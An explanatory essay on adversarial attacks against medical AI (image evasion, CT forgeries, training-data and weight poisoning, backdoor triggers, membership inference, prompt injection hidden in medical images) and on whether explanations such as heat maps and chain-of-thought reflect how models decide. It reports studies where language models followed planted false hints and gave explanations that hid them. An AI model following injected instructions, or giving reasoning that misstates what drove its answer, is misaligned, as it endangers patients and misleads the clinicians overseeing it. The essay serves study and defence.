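Faint adversarial changes to an image matter only if someone has both a reason and enough access to make them. In medicine the most obvious reason is money. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) describes how US doctors and hospitals already shape their billing records to get more claims paid. It calls medical fraud a $250 billion industry, and insurers increasingly use machine learning to detect it. If an insurer pays for removing a mole only when a network classifies a photograph of it as malignant, a dishonest dermatologist profits from any photograph that gets this result, even if the mole is benign.

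The dermatologist takes and submits the photograph as part of the job, but most other attackers need to break into a computer. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) gives several examples. A criminal could alter a few scans in a hospital's archive and demand money to reveal which ones. A company could sabotage a competitor's research, and a hostile state could add a tumour to a politician's scan, hoping the politician will resign. Thieves may also want the model itself or the patient data it learned from.

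### The NIST taxonomy

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a NIST taxonomy, sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker controls and knows. The goal may be to make a system unavailable, make it give wrong outputs or extract private information. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its training data, while a black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. White-box tests mainly show how bad an attack could be, but black-box attacks are closer to what an outsider could do.

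| NIST name | When it happens | What the attacker must reach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | In use | The input | A wrong output for the altered case |
| Data poisoning | Training | Some of the training data | Errors in general or on chosen cases |
| Backdoor poisoning | Training and use | Some training data, then the input | Errors whenever a hidden trigger is present |
| Model poisoning | Training or supply | The model's weights | Errors that the attacker has chosen |
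| Model extraction | In use | The ability to submit inputs | Knowledge of the model, or a copy of it |
| Membership inference and data reconstruction | In use | The ability to submit inputs | Information about patients in the training data |
| Indirect prompt injection | In use | Material that a language model reads | The model follows the attacker's instructions |

An attacker who can edit the system's output, for example by changing a report in the patient's record, doesn't need any of these methods. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the surrounding computers to ordinary cybersecurity.

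### Altered images

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson, Chung and colleagues tested evasion on three networks they had trained themselves: one to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, one to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and one to detect melanoma in photographs of skin. The table shows the share of test images each network classified correctly.

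| Test images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Invisible change, prepared on the network itself | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invisible change, prepared on another network | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Visible patch, prepared on another network | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Visible patch taken from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

With full access to a network, the researchers could make it misclassify every image. Real attackers would rarely have that access, so the researchers also designed image changes using a separately trained network and tested them on the target. These changes worked on almost every retinal image, but the target still classified more than a third of the skin images correctly. The test was fairly easy for the attacker because both networks had the same architecture. Patches taken from real images reduced accuracy much less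 than specially designed patches, so covering part of the image explains little of the designed patches' effect.

In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of transfer on a larger scale, with seven networks, seven attack methods and four sets of medical images. When they prepared an attack on one convolutional network and tried it on another, the second gave a wrong answer 72–82% of the time. Between vision transformers, a newer type of network that relates every part of an image to every other part, the figure was 91–93%.

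These rates are weak evidence about clinical systems. The researchers used networks trained on ordinary photographs, without further training for the medical tasks, and counted every misclassified image as a success. A network that guessed among the nine tissue types in one of the datasets would be wrong 89% of the time without any attack. Making the changes 16 times larger raised the success rate between convolutional networks only from 75.5% to 79.0%, which also suggests that many of the errors had another cause. The study did not test transfer between the two types of network. The 2018 experiment is better evidence that attacks transfer, because its networks were accurate before they were attacked.

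### Forged scans that mislead doctors

Mirsky and colleagues used a neural network that generates images to add lung tumours to CT scans or remove them. These forgeries change what a scan shows, so they can mislead people as well as programs. Three radiologists read 80 scans, 60 of them forged, without knowing about the tampering. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of their readings of scans with added tumours. They reported a healthy patient in 94% of their readings of scans with tumours removed, although the counts in the paper's detailed table give 90%. A prize-winning lung cancer network also found cancer in all 30 scans with added tumours.

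The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. The added tumours still misled them in 60% of readings, and the removals in 87%. These figures are rough because each comes from only five scans. Cruder forgeries were much less convincing. When the team pasted real tumours into ten scans automatically, one of the radiologists recognised every fake, but also rejected three of ten genuine scans.

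The team also showed that an intruder could reach the images by covertly connecting a device to a working hospital's network, then intercepting and altering scans from its CT scanner. The hospital's imaging network did not encrypt the scans, and the software supplier, with more than 2,000 installations, told the team that encryption was not common practice. *Medical Device Image Tampering* (2019), a briefing from the US health department (HHS), covered the technique and ways to counter it. Using a radiologist instead of a neural network would not have protected these patients, because the forgeries misled both and the weakness was in how the hospital moved and stored its images.

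### Poisoned training data

Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything, which developers usually notice in its test scores. Targeted poisoning changes the answers in only a few cases and is much harder to detect. Language models are exposed to it because developers train them on text from the open web, where anyone can publish.

Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, tested how little false text an attacker would need by inserting AI-written medical misinformation into the Pile, a widely used collection of training text. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), or 0.001%, with false claims about vaccines. This took about 2,000 articles, and the resulting model produced 4.8% more harmful content.

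If that is a relative increase, a model that gave 200 harmful answers in every 1,000 would now give about 210. Users would be unlikely to notice such a small change. According to NYU Langone, the research team's institution, the most popular open-source benchmarks could not detect the poisoned models either. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* describes a similar problem with poisoned fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to particular tasks. The altered models scored about as well as before on medical questions.

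Alber and colleagues placed their articles directly in the training data. A real attacker would have to publish them where developers collect text, and the developers' filters might remove them. But writing the articles would not be much of an obstacle, since the team generated 150,000 in a day.

An attacker who can alter the finished model doesn't need to change its training data. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers inserted false biomedical facts by changing 1.1% of a language model's weights, and its performance on other biomedical tasks held up. This could affect hospitals that never train a model from scratch. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* points out that clinical researchers often build on models that others have trained and shared.

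### Hidden triggers

A model with a backdoor is accurate until it receives an input that contains a particular pattern, the trigger. The attacker adds the trigger to some of the training images and gives them all the same label. The network learns that the trigger predicts the label, so a backdoor is in effect a shortcut that the attacker has planted. Once the model is in use, the attacker can add the trigger to any image to get that label. Vassilev and colleagues cite a face recognition experiment in which the triggers were physical objects such as sunglasses and earrings.

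Testing a network won't reveal a backdoor unless some of the test images contain the trigger. Some defences try to reconstruct the trigger or look for unusual activity inside the network, but they generally assume that the trigger is a fixed pattern. Vassilev and colleagues also cite the more basic difficulty that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data without some assumption about the attack.

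### Copying a model or recovering patient data

An outsider can find out how a model works by submitting inputs and studying the answers. This is called model extraction, and one way to do it is to train a second network to give the same answers. The copy may be valuable in itself, and the attacker can also use it to prepare altered images before trying them on the original.

Other attacks target the patients whose data trained the model. Data reconstruction recovers the content of training records, and membership inference determines whether a particular person's record was among them. Membership alone can reveal a diagnosis, for example if everybody in the training data had HIV. Networks often give more confident answers for cases they trained on, so high confidence is a clue to membership. Encrypting the records during training doesn't remove this clue, because it comes from the finished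 model's outputs.

The danger can vary greatly between patients. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that someone's record is in the training data, and has a test that flags 60% of people whose records are there and 40% of everyone else. A positive result raises the probability only to 1.5%. But for an unusual record that the network has memorised closely, the corresponding figures might be 60% and 0.1%, and a positive result would then raise the probability to 86%. A low average success rate could therefore hide a serious risk to people with rare conditions.

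### Instructions hidden in medical images

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested four models that can read both images and text. They used images, including liver scans, skin photographs and tissue slides, from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. In 594 trials, they added an instruction to ignore the cancer, placing it in the accompanying text, the image itself or the image before it. The table shows how often each model missed the cancer.

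| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Faint text made the instruction much less effective against the two Claude models but not against the other two. The models date from 2024 and missed many obvious cancers even without an attack, so a clinic could not have relied on them. Every image contained a cancer, so the study could not test whether an instruction would make a model report one that wasn't there.

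Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, used 100 clips of surgical video to test whether somewhat newer models could be made to miss findings or report false ones. A misleading text instruction reduced the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the four models, from 80% to 45%. In ten clips without bleeding, a false caption reporting bleeding reduced Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy from 70% to 3%. Asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably help. When a caption falsely denied visible bleeding, step-by-step reasoning raised Qwen's accuracy from 42% to 67% but lowered that of OpenAI's o4-mini from 50% to 37%.

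For these attacks, the attacker only has to place words where the model will read them, and needs no mathematics or knowledge of the model's weights. Clusmann and colleagues point out that hospitals routinely receive images from outside, sometimes on an unprotected disc.

### Real incidents and ordinary cyberattacks

All the medical results above come from experiments, and none of the studies reports a real attack on a patient's care. In 2019 Finlayson and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found a sophisticated adversarial attack in health care, although simpler manipulation of billing systems was extremely common.

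Vassilev and colleagues list real attacks in other fields. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found that applicants fraudulently seeking unemployment benefits had made more than 80,000 attempts to get past its face recognition with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. Another investigation found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial detector of fraudulent sites could not classify confidently. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping and blurring instead of calculating which change would best fool the detector. If clinical systems become targets, the first attacks may well be just as simple.

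Hospitals already face serious attacks that exploit no weakness in AI. In their surgical study, Zhang and colleagues note that ransomware and similar threats grew between 2010 and 2024 and compromise millions of patient records each year. Ransomware locks a hospital's files until the hospital pays, whether or not the hospital uses a neural network. A thief who copies the patient database gets complete records and doesn't need to infer who was in a training set.

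Sceptics doubt that anyone would bother with adversarial attacks. In Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019), Matthew Lungren of Stanford said there were "a lot of easier ways to defraud the system". Finlayson agreed that a murderer would have better methods than altering a scan. An insider with access to the image archive could also delete a scan or swap two patients' files without calculating an invisible change.

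But the simpler methods are also easier to catch. In the dermatology example, a fraudster might first submit a photograph of another patient's malignant mole. The insurer could then check that each photograph matches the patient. An invisibly altered photograph of the patient's own mole would pass that check, and if the mole was borderline, even an expert reviewer might not object to the diagnosis. Finlayson and colleagues expect fraud to become more sophisticated in this way as insurers automate more of their checks.

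A single poisoned model could give wrong answers in every hospital that uses it, whereas swapping files affects one patient at a time. For an X-ray classifier inside a well-protected hospital network, the sceptics are probably right that ransomware deserves more attention. Their case is weaker for software that decides whether to pay the person who supplies its input, and for language models that read documents from strangers, because the argument about insiders doesn't apply to those models.

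### Defences and their limits

Digital signatures protect images against later tampering. The scanner calculates a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the image, and signs it so that other software can check it. Mirsky and colleagues found that the standard format for medical images already supported signatures, but they had not seen a hospital archive use them. A valid signature shows only that the image has not changed since the scanner signed it, so it doesn't help if a dermatologist tilts the camera to get a particular answer or attaches a patch to the lens.

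Developers can record the provenance of training data, meaning where each item came from and who has changed it. A hospital can do this for its own scans, but it is much harder for text from millions of websites. Developers can also search for suspicious items and remove them. This works best when the poisoned share is fairly large, so 0.001% is a difficult case. Alber and colleagues propose checking a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships. This can catch a false claim about a well-known drug, but not a false claim about a relationship missing from the database.

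Access controls limit who can change images, data and weights, and how many inputs an outsider can submit. They offer little protection against people who need access for their work. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 inputs, so a limit on inputs would have to be strict.

Defences against attacks have often failed. Vassilev and colleagues describe one team that bypassed 10 methods for detecting adversarial examples and another that defeated 13 defences. In the cancer study, adding an instruction to behave ethically cut the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%. For the other three models, neither this instruction nor a second copy of the model acting as a supervisor helped.

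When attacks are rare, most alarms are false even with a good filter. If one in 10,000 incoming letters contains a hidden instruction, a filter that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of harmless letters will raise about 100 false alarms for each attack it catches, and staff may soon stop checking the alarms.

Hospitals are also slow to install new defences. Finlayson and colleagues noted in 2018 that most US hospitals were still using disease codes from 1978 in 2013. *Medical LLMs Exposed to Prompt Injection Risks* reports that existing rules do not require developers to test models against attacks, and the EU's new cybersecurity duties for AI in medical devices will not apply until August 2028.

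Since some attacks will get through, hospitals can also limit what a model can do. A language model that summarises letters from other clinics doesn't need to change prescriptions or send records outside the hospital. Without permission to do either, it can still be made to write a false summary by a hidden instruction, but it can't change a prescription or send a record. A clinician who also reads the letter may notice that the summary is wrong, though reading every letter removes much of the reason for using the model.

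## Can anyone check how a network reached its answer?

A network can pass its tests while relying on a chest tube, a hospital's scanner or a trigger that an attacker has planted. Someone who could see how it reached its answers might find the fault before it harmed patients. Secrecy is one obstacle, and another is that the calculations are hard to interpret. Anyone with a copy of a network can repeat every multiplication behind an output, but a doctor can't tell from billions of multiplications whether the network responded to the lung or to something else.

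### Why weights do not read as reasons

In a simple regression model, each weight belongs to a named input. If "low blood pressure" has a weight of 0.7, it roughly doubles the odds of the outcome for every patient who has it. A weight in the middle of CheXNet connects one unnamed unit to another, and its effect depends on millions of other weights.

A weight's size doesn't show how much it matters, either. Most units pass on a positive sum unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. An engineer could double everything that enters such a unit and halve the weights that leave it, and no diagnosis would change. Reordering the units of a layer, together with their connections, also rearranges the weights without changing any diagnosis, and 64 units have more than 10⁸⁹ possible orders.

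*On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (Fan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) adds that companies profit from keeping models opaque, and that experts may not understand the task well enough to recognise a good explanation. It also points out that nonlinearity alone does not make a model opaque, because people can read decision trees, which are nonlinear.

People want different things from an explanation. A clinician has a minute or two to decide whether to believe one output about one patient. Developers look for patterns over thousands of cases and can use a method that is sometimes wrong, because they can test what it suggests. Regulators need evidence they can check without relying on the manufacturer's word. US law exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device only if, among other conditions, a health professional can independently review the basis for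 its recommendations. Patients may care most about what would change the result. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (Mamun, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh, 2026) gives the example of a blood-glucose alarm, which is more useful if it also shows a change that would have prevented the abnormal reading.

### How heat maps work

The simplest heat map uses the same kind of gradient calculation as training and adversarial attacks. Software calculates how much a small change in each pixel would change the score for a diagnosis, then highlights the pixels with the largest effect.

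Small changes can be misleading. Suppose that a score rises in step with the brightness of a patch of lung until the brightness reaches 0.6, and then levels off. If the patch has a brightness of 0.9, its gradient is zero, so the heat map leaves it blank even though it produced the whole score. A method called integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of images running from a baseline $\bar{x}$, often a black image, to the real image $x$:

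$$E(x)=(x-\bar{x})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(\bar{x}+\alpha(x-\bar{x})\big)}{\partial x}\,d\alpha$$

The patch now gets 0.6, the amount it added to the score. But a completely black pixel is identical to a black baseline, so it always gets zero. This is a problem for detecting a collapsed lung, where the escaped air shows up as a dark area.

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017, works on the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, $A^k$, instead of the pixels. For a diagnosis *c* with score $y^c$, Grad-CAM gives each feature a weight equal to the average gradient over the *Z* cells of its map, then adds up the weighted maps:

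$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

For CheXNet, this gives essentially the same map as the formula in the first section, except that it removes negative values. Unlike that formula, it also works for networks with a different final stage.

A doctor reading the map can't see where the evidence counts, on balance, against the diagnosis, because the formula replaces negative totals with 0. Suppose one feature has a weight of 0.5 and another −0.2. A cell where they have values of 3 and 1 gets 1.3, while a cell where they have values of 0 and 4 gets −0.8, which becomes 0. The map is also coarse. CheXNet's last feature maps are 7 by 7 grids, so each cell stands for a square of 32 by 32 pixels, and the smooth outlines on the finished picture come from stretching 49 numbers over the whole X-ray.

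### Do heat maps reflect the network?

A convincing heat map might highlight the lung whatever the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, working back from the output one layer at a time, and recalculated the heat maps at each stage. If a heat map depends on what the network has learned, it should change as more layers are randomised.

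Plain gradients and Grad-CAM produced different pictures for a ruined network than for a working one. But guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while calculating the gradient, produced almost the same picture for both. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM. The pictures from these two guided methods resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects and involves no training.

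With integrated gradients, a bird was still visible in the heat map after several layers had been randomised, so someone judging by eye would have missed how much the map had changed. A statistical comparison that accounted for positive and negative values found almost no relation to the original map.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised their training examples but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the images. Adebayo and colleagues argue that if an explanation stays the same when a network is trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, it cannot be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

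Passing these tests doesn't show that a method is right, since its output can depend on the weights and still point to the wrong place. More recent methods have similar problems. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several families of methods, including some that intervene on a network's internals, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-imaging study that found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing every explanation against explicit alternatives, as a statistician would.

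Saporta and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared heat maps with radiologists' outlines of ten conditions. One measure divided the area two outlines share by the total area they cover. If each covers 100 pixels and they share 50, the score is 50/150, or 0.33. Grad-CAM generally did best of seven methods, but all seven matched the reference outlines significantly less well than a separate group of radiologists did. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind the radiologists on small findings and those with complicated shapes.

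A heat map may match poorly because it misrepresents the network, or because it correctly shows that the network relied on the wrong part of the image. Either way, it fails a clinician who wants to know where the disease is. But in the second case it would help a developer searching for shortcuts, so this kind of test can't settle whether heat maps are useful for finding faults.

### Shapley values

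Much hospital data comes as tables of ages, blood results and diagnoses. Here a common method is to divide the credit for a prediction among the inputs with a formula from game theory, the Shapley value. Let *N* be the set of *n* inputs and $v(S)$ the model's output when it knows only the inputs in the set *S*. The credit for input *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\Big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\Big]$$

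An input's Shapley value is the average difference it makes to a model's output when the inputs are added one by one in every possible order. Suppose a model puts the risk of sepsis at 10% with no information, 20% given only a fever, 30% given only low blood pressure, and 70% given both. Fever adds 10 percentage points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 25 points. Low blood pressure gets 35. Together they account for the full rise from 10% to 70%.

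With 20 inputs there are about a million sets of inputs to evaluate, so software such as SHAP, by Lundberg and Lee (2017), relies on approximations. It also needs a way to represent missing inputs. Replacing them with values from other patients can create combinations that no real patient has, and the credit each input gets then depends partly on how the model handles those combinations.

The attribution also describes the model rather than the disease. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) note in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* that such methods show which inputs influenced a prediction but not what associations the model has learned. A large attribution to "previous antibiotics" could arise because antibiotics indicate an earlier infection, or because one hospital records them more carefully.

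### Models that people can read

An alternative is to build a model that needs no separate explanation. Caruana and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, used a type that gives the probability of death, *p*, as a sum of curves:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i<j}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Each $f_j$ is a graph of how one input, such as age, changes the risk. Each $f_{ij}$ covers a pair of inputs and can be drawn as a coloured map. A doctor can look at every part of the model, and the parts add up exactly to its output.

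The study grew out of a project from the 1990s to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. The most accurate model then was a neural network, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a third model, made up of readable rules learned from the same data, included a rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

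In the data, pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment was very effective. A hospital that used the prediction of low risk to send them home would have withheld the treatment that made the prediction accurate. The team chose logistic regression over the network for use with patients, because the network had probably learned the asthma pattern too and might have learned others that nobody could see.

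The readable model learned the same pattern, but the researchers could see it on a graph and correct it. Deleting asthma from the data would have worked less well, because a model can partly recover it from related inputs such as wheezing. In this case, using a readable model reduced accuracy little or not at all. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly above the 0.846 of a random forest, an opaque method that combines many decision trees.

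A test score would not have exposed the asthma problem, because the test patients had received the same intensive care. External validation might have missed it too, because other hospitals also treat asthma patients cautiously. A reader with medical knowledge had to spot it, and this rule was unusually easy to recognise as dangerous. A subtler error among dozens of graphs could pass unnoticed.

### Finding out why COVID-19 detectors failed

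DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined a type of network that many teams published early in the pandemic. The training images of patients with COVID-19 came from different sources than those of patients without it. The networks' AUC fell from about 0.99 on images from the training sources to about 0.70 on images from elsewhere.

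Heat maps suggested the reason, as some highlighted the lungs but many also highlighted the text markers in the corners or the edges of the image. The researchers then trained another network to redraw an X-ray so that the detector would change its answer, and this network altered the markers as well as the lungs. Finally, they moved markers between images and confirmed that this changed the detectors' outputs.

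The last step made the evidence much stronger because it tested the suspicion directly instead of relying on the picture. The external test had already shown that something was wrong, so the explanations added only the cause. Knowing the cause is still useful to developers, because a fall in AUC doesn't show them what to fix. Once they know it, they can crop out markers or collect both kinds of image from the same hospitals.

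### Do explanations help clinicians?

Clinicians usually lack the time, the many images and the reason for suspicion that DeGrave and colleagues had. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) showed 457 US hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Some cases came with predictions from a sound model and others with predictions from a deliberately biased one that might, for example, rate pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps.

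Without any model, they were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the predictions added or removed.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The harm from the biased model was much larger than the benefit from the sound one, and heat maps did not reliably reduce that harm. They recovered an estimated 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), which is consistent with no benefit but also with undoing more than half of the damage.

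The clinicians were answering survey questions, and they might take more care with real patients. Training might also help, since about two-thirds of them did not know that AI models could be systematically biased. But the biases in the study were crude. If doctors miss an error when the heat map covers the wrong part of the chest, they are even less likely to notice one when it covers the right part but the network has misread it.

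### A language model's written reasoning

In chain-of-thought, a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. This often improves the answer, and the steps look like an explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 14 of 35 recent medical AI papers using the technique relied on it to show how the model reached its answer. The count is approximate because a language model classified the papers.

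The steps a network writes out may not be what produced its answer. Barez and colleagues expect the answer in a faithful account to depend on the steps, and to change when an important step is changed. They also expect the account to include everything that made a major difference, and the reasoning to be sound, although a faithful account of bad reasoning would include its errors.

A model's account of how it reached an answer can differ greatly from the calculation it performed. Researchers who examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59 found that it combined a rough estimate with something like a lookup table. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, as children learn at school.

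Afolabi and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. They added a hint that named a wrong option as correct, then checked whether the models followed it and whether their explanations mentioned it.

| Model | Followed the false hint | Fall in accuracy (points) | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 | 51% |
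| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 | Almost never |

A clinician who read only the explanation would usually not have known why the model chose that answer. The hint was unusually blunt, and a model trained to follow instructions may treat it as information from someone who knows the answer. Still, a referral letter that names the wrong diagnosis could have a similar effect. Barez and colleagues acknowledge the objection that hint tests can overstate the problem. An explanation that omits the hint is incomplete, but the steps it does contain may still have influenced the answer.

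In another experiment, Afolabi and colleagues required each reasoning step to quote a piece of the question, then blacked out these quotations one at a time. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. The researchers take this as likely evidence, though not proof, that the stated reasons did not drive the answers. This result can be misread, however, because exam questions contain several clues to the same diagnosis. A doctor who cites fever, cough and cloudy lung tissue might still diagnose pneumonia if any one of them were missing, even though all three reasons were genuine.

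They also report that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong. The correction rate is based on only the eight questions that ChatGPT-5 originally got wrong. Overall accuracy fell by one to five points after removals. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls the experiment the closest existing solution to measuring faithfulness in medicine, but notes that it was small and used only multiple-choice questions.

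In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited questions and checked whether the models' reasoning reflected the changes. In one example, they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness", but Llama-3.1-8B still discussed the acute form and chose the same drug. Across 11 fairly small models whose reasoning was available, 72.9% of edits to clinical details such as severity, negation, age or sex neither changed the answer nor were mentioned in the reasoning.

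Keeping the same answer was usually acceptable, since two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. The worry is that the explanations so often didn't reflect the edit, although a good explanation may also skip a detail that makes no difference. Low rates aren't necessarily reassuring either. Meditron-7B had the lowest rate, 26%, but it answered only 24% of the original questions correctly and often changed its answers when the wording changed.

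Two other results from Xu and colleagues are stronger evidence. Accuracy didn't change when they corrupted the written reasoning or when they asked for the answer without any reasoning, so on these questions the models evidently didn't need the steps they wrote. Harder problems might force a model to use its written steps, but newer models need them less and less. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) describe a way to detect concepts that a model is ready to put into words, which they used to find reasoning that never appeared in the output.

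### Is an explanation necessary?

Rudin (2019), in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead*, objects to post hoc explanations on principle. An explanation that always agreed with the network would be as complicated as the network, so a simpler one must sometimes be wrong. Fan and colleagues make the same point and add that users often don't know where the errors lie. Rudin also illustrates how little the position of a bright patch reveals. The heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog are nearly identical.

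Rudin recommends using readable models for high-stakes decisions wherever they perform as well as opaque ones, as they often do on tables of meaningful data. The pneumonia study supports this. The claim is harder to defend for X-rays, where the inputs are pixels. Researchers have built image networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples and show those examples to the user. But the network also learns its measure of similarity, so a doctor may see that two patches count as alike without knowing whether the network matched the tissue or the scanner's noise.

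*Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) argues that doctors have never insisted on explanations. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand how lithium works. Plausible theories about mechanisms have also led them to use treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. On this view, hospitals should ask for careful evidence that a system is accurate at a specific task, and should not give up accuracy for an explanation.

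The comparison with drugs is partly persuasive. A tablet has the same ingredients in every hospital, whereas a network's input depends on local scanners, staff and records. Drug trials also measure whether patients get better, while most tests of networks measure agreement with a label, and the asthma model would have passed that kind of test. A defender of London can rightly answer that the model would have failed a trial comparing deaths among patients treated with and without it, but patients might have died in such a trial to reveal a fault that a graph showed without putting anyone at risk.

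Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, reject using explanations to reassure a doctor or patient about a single decision. They argue that a person has to interpret a heat map, and that people tend to assume the network used the same evidence they would have used. They accept that explanations can help developers find faults, but want hospitals to rely on thorough internal and external validation. Jabbour and colleagues' later results fit their argument, and DeGrave and colleagues' work fits the exception they make for developers.

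Rudin and London disagree most where a readable model is less accurate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and an opaque network detects 45 of them while a readable model detects 40. Choosing the readable model means missing five more patients but having a better chance of noticing a fault that might affect many more. If the two are equally accurate, London gives no reason to prefer the opaque network. If nobody has tested the opaque network at other hospitals, as with most of the brain tumour models that Brak and colleagues reviewed, the evidence London asks for doesn't exist yet.

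### Reading individual neurons

Participants in this dispute assumed that nobody could read a large network directly. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a network's internal parts compute, aims to make this possible. For years, its main difficulty was that a single neuron, or unit, seemed to respond to unrelated things. In one image network, the same neuron responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts, and studied that network instead.

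In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers had misread this evidence. The neuron for cats and cars apparently detected a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Cammarata also examined a language model with 32 billion weights, treating each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Roughly 90% had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the exact figures depend on what counts as one thing.

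Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar conclusion at Anthropic in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what each neuron adds to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron appears to have two unrelated functions when judged by the texts that activate it, which involve the author of the fourth Gospel and John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, but its output has the same function in both cases, which is to add the name "John".

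Researchers can also test descriptions of neurons by using them to make predictions. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had software agents write a short description of each neuron in the study. A second model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would respond to a passage, with 95% accuracy. This check is useful, but it used random text for comparison, which is easier to rule out than a passage on a closely related subject. The researchers also found that some neurons do respond to a mix of meanings.

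Other specialists are more cautious. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called Cammarata's work interesting but said it did not significantly change the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Researchers could know what most neurons do and still understand few of the calculations they perform together, much as a list of every employee's job title would not explain why a bank refused a loan.

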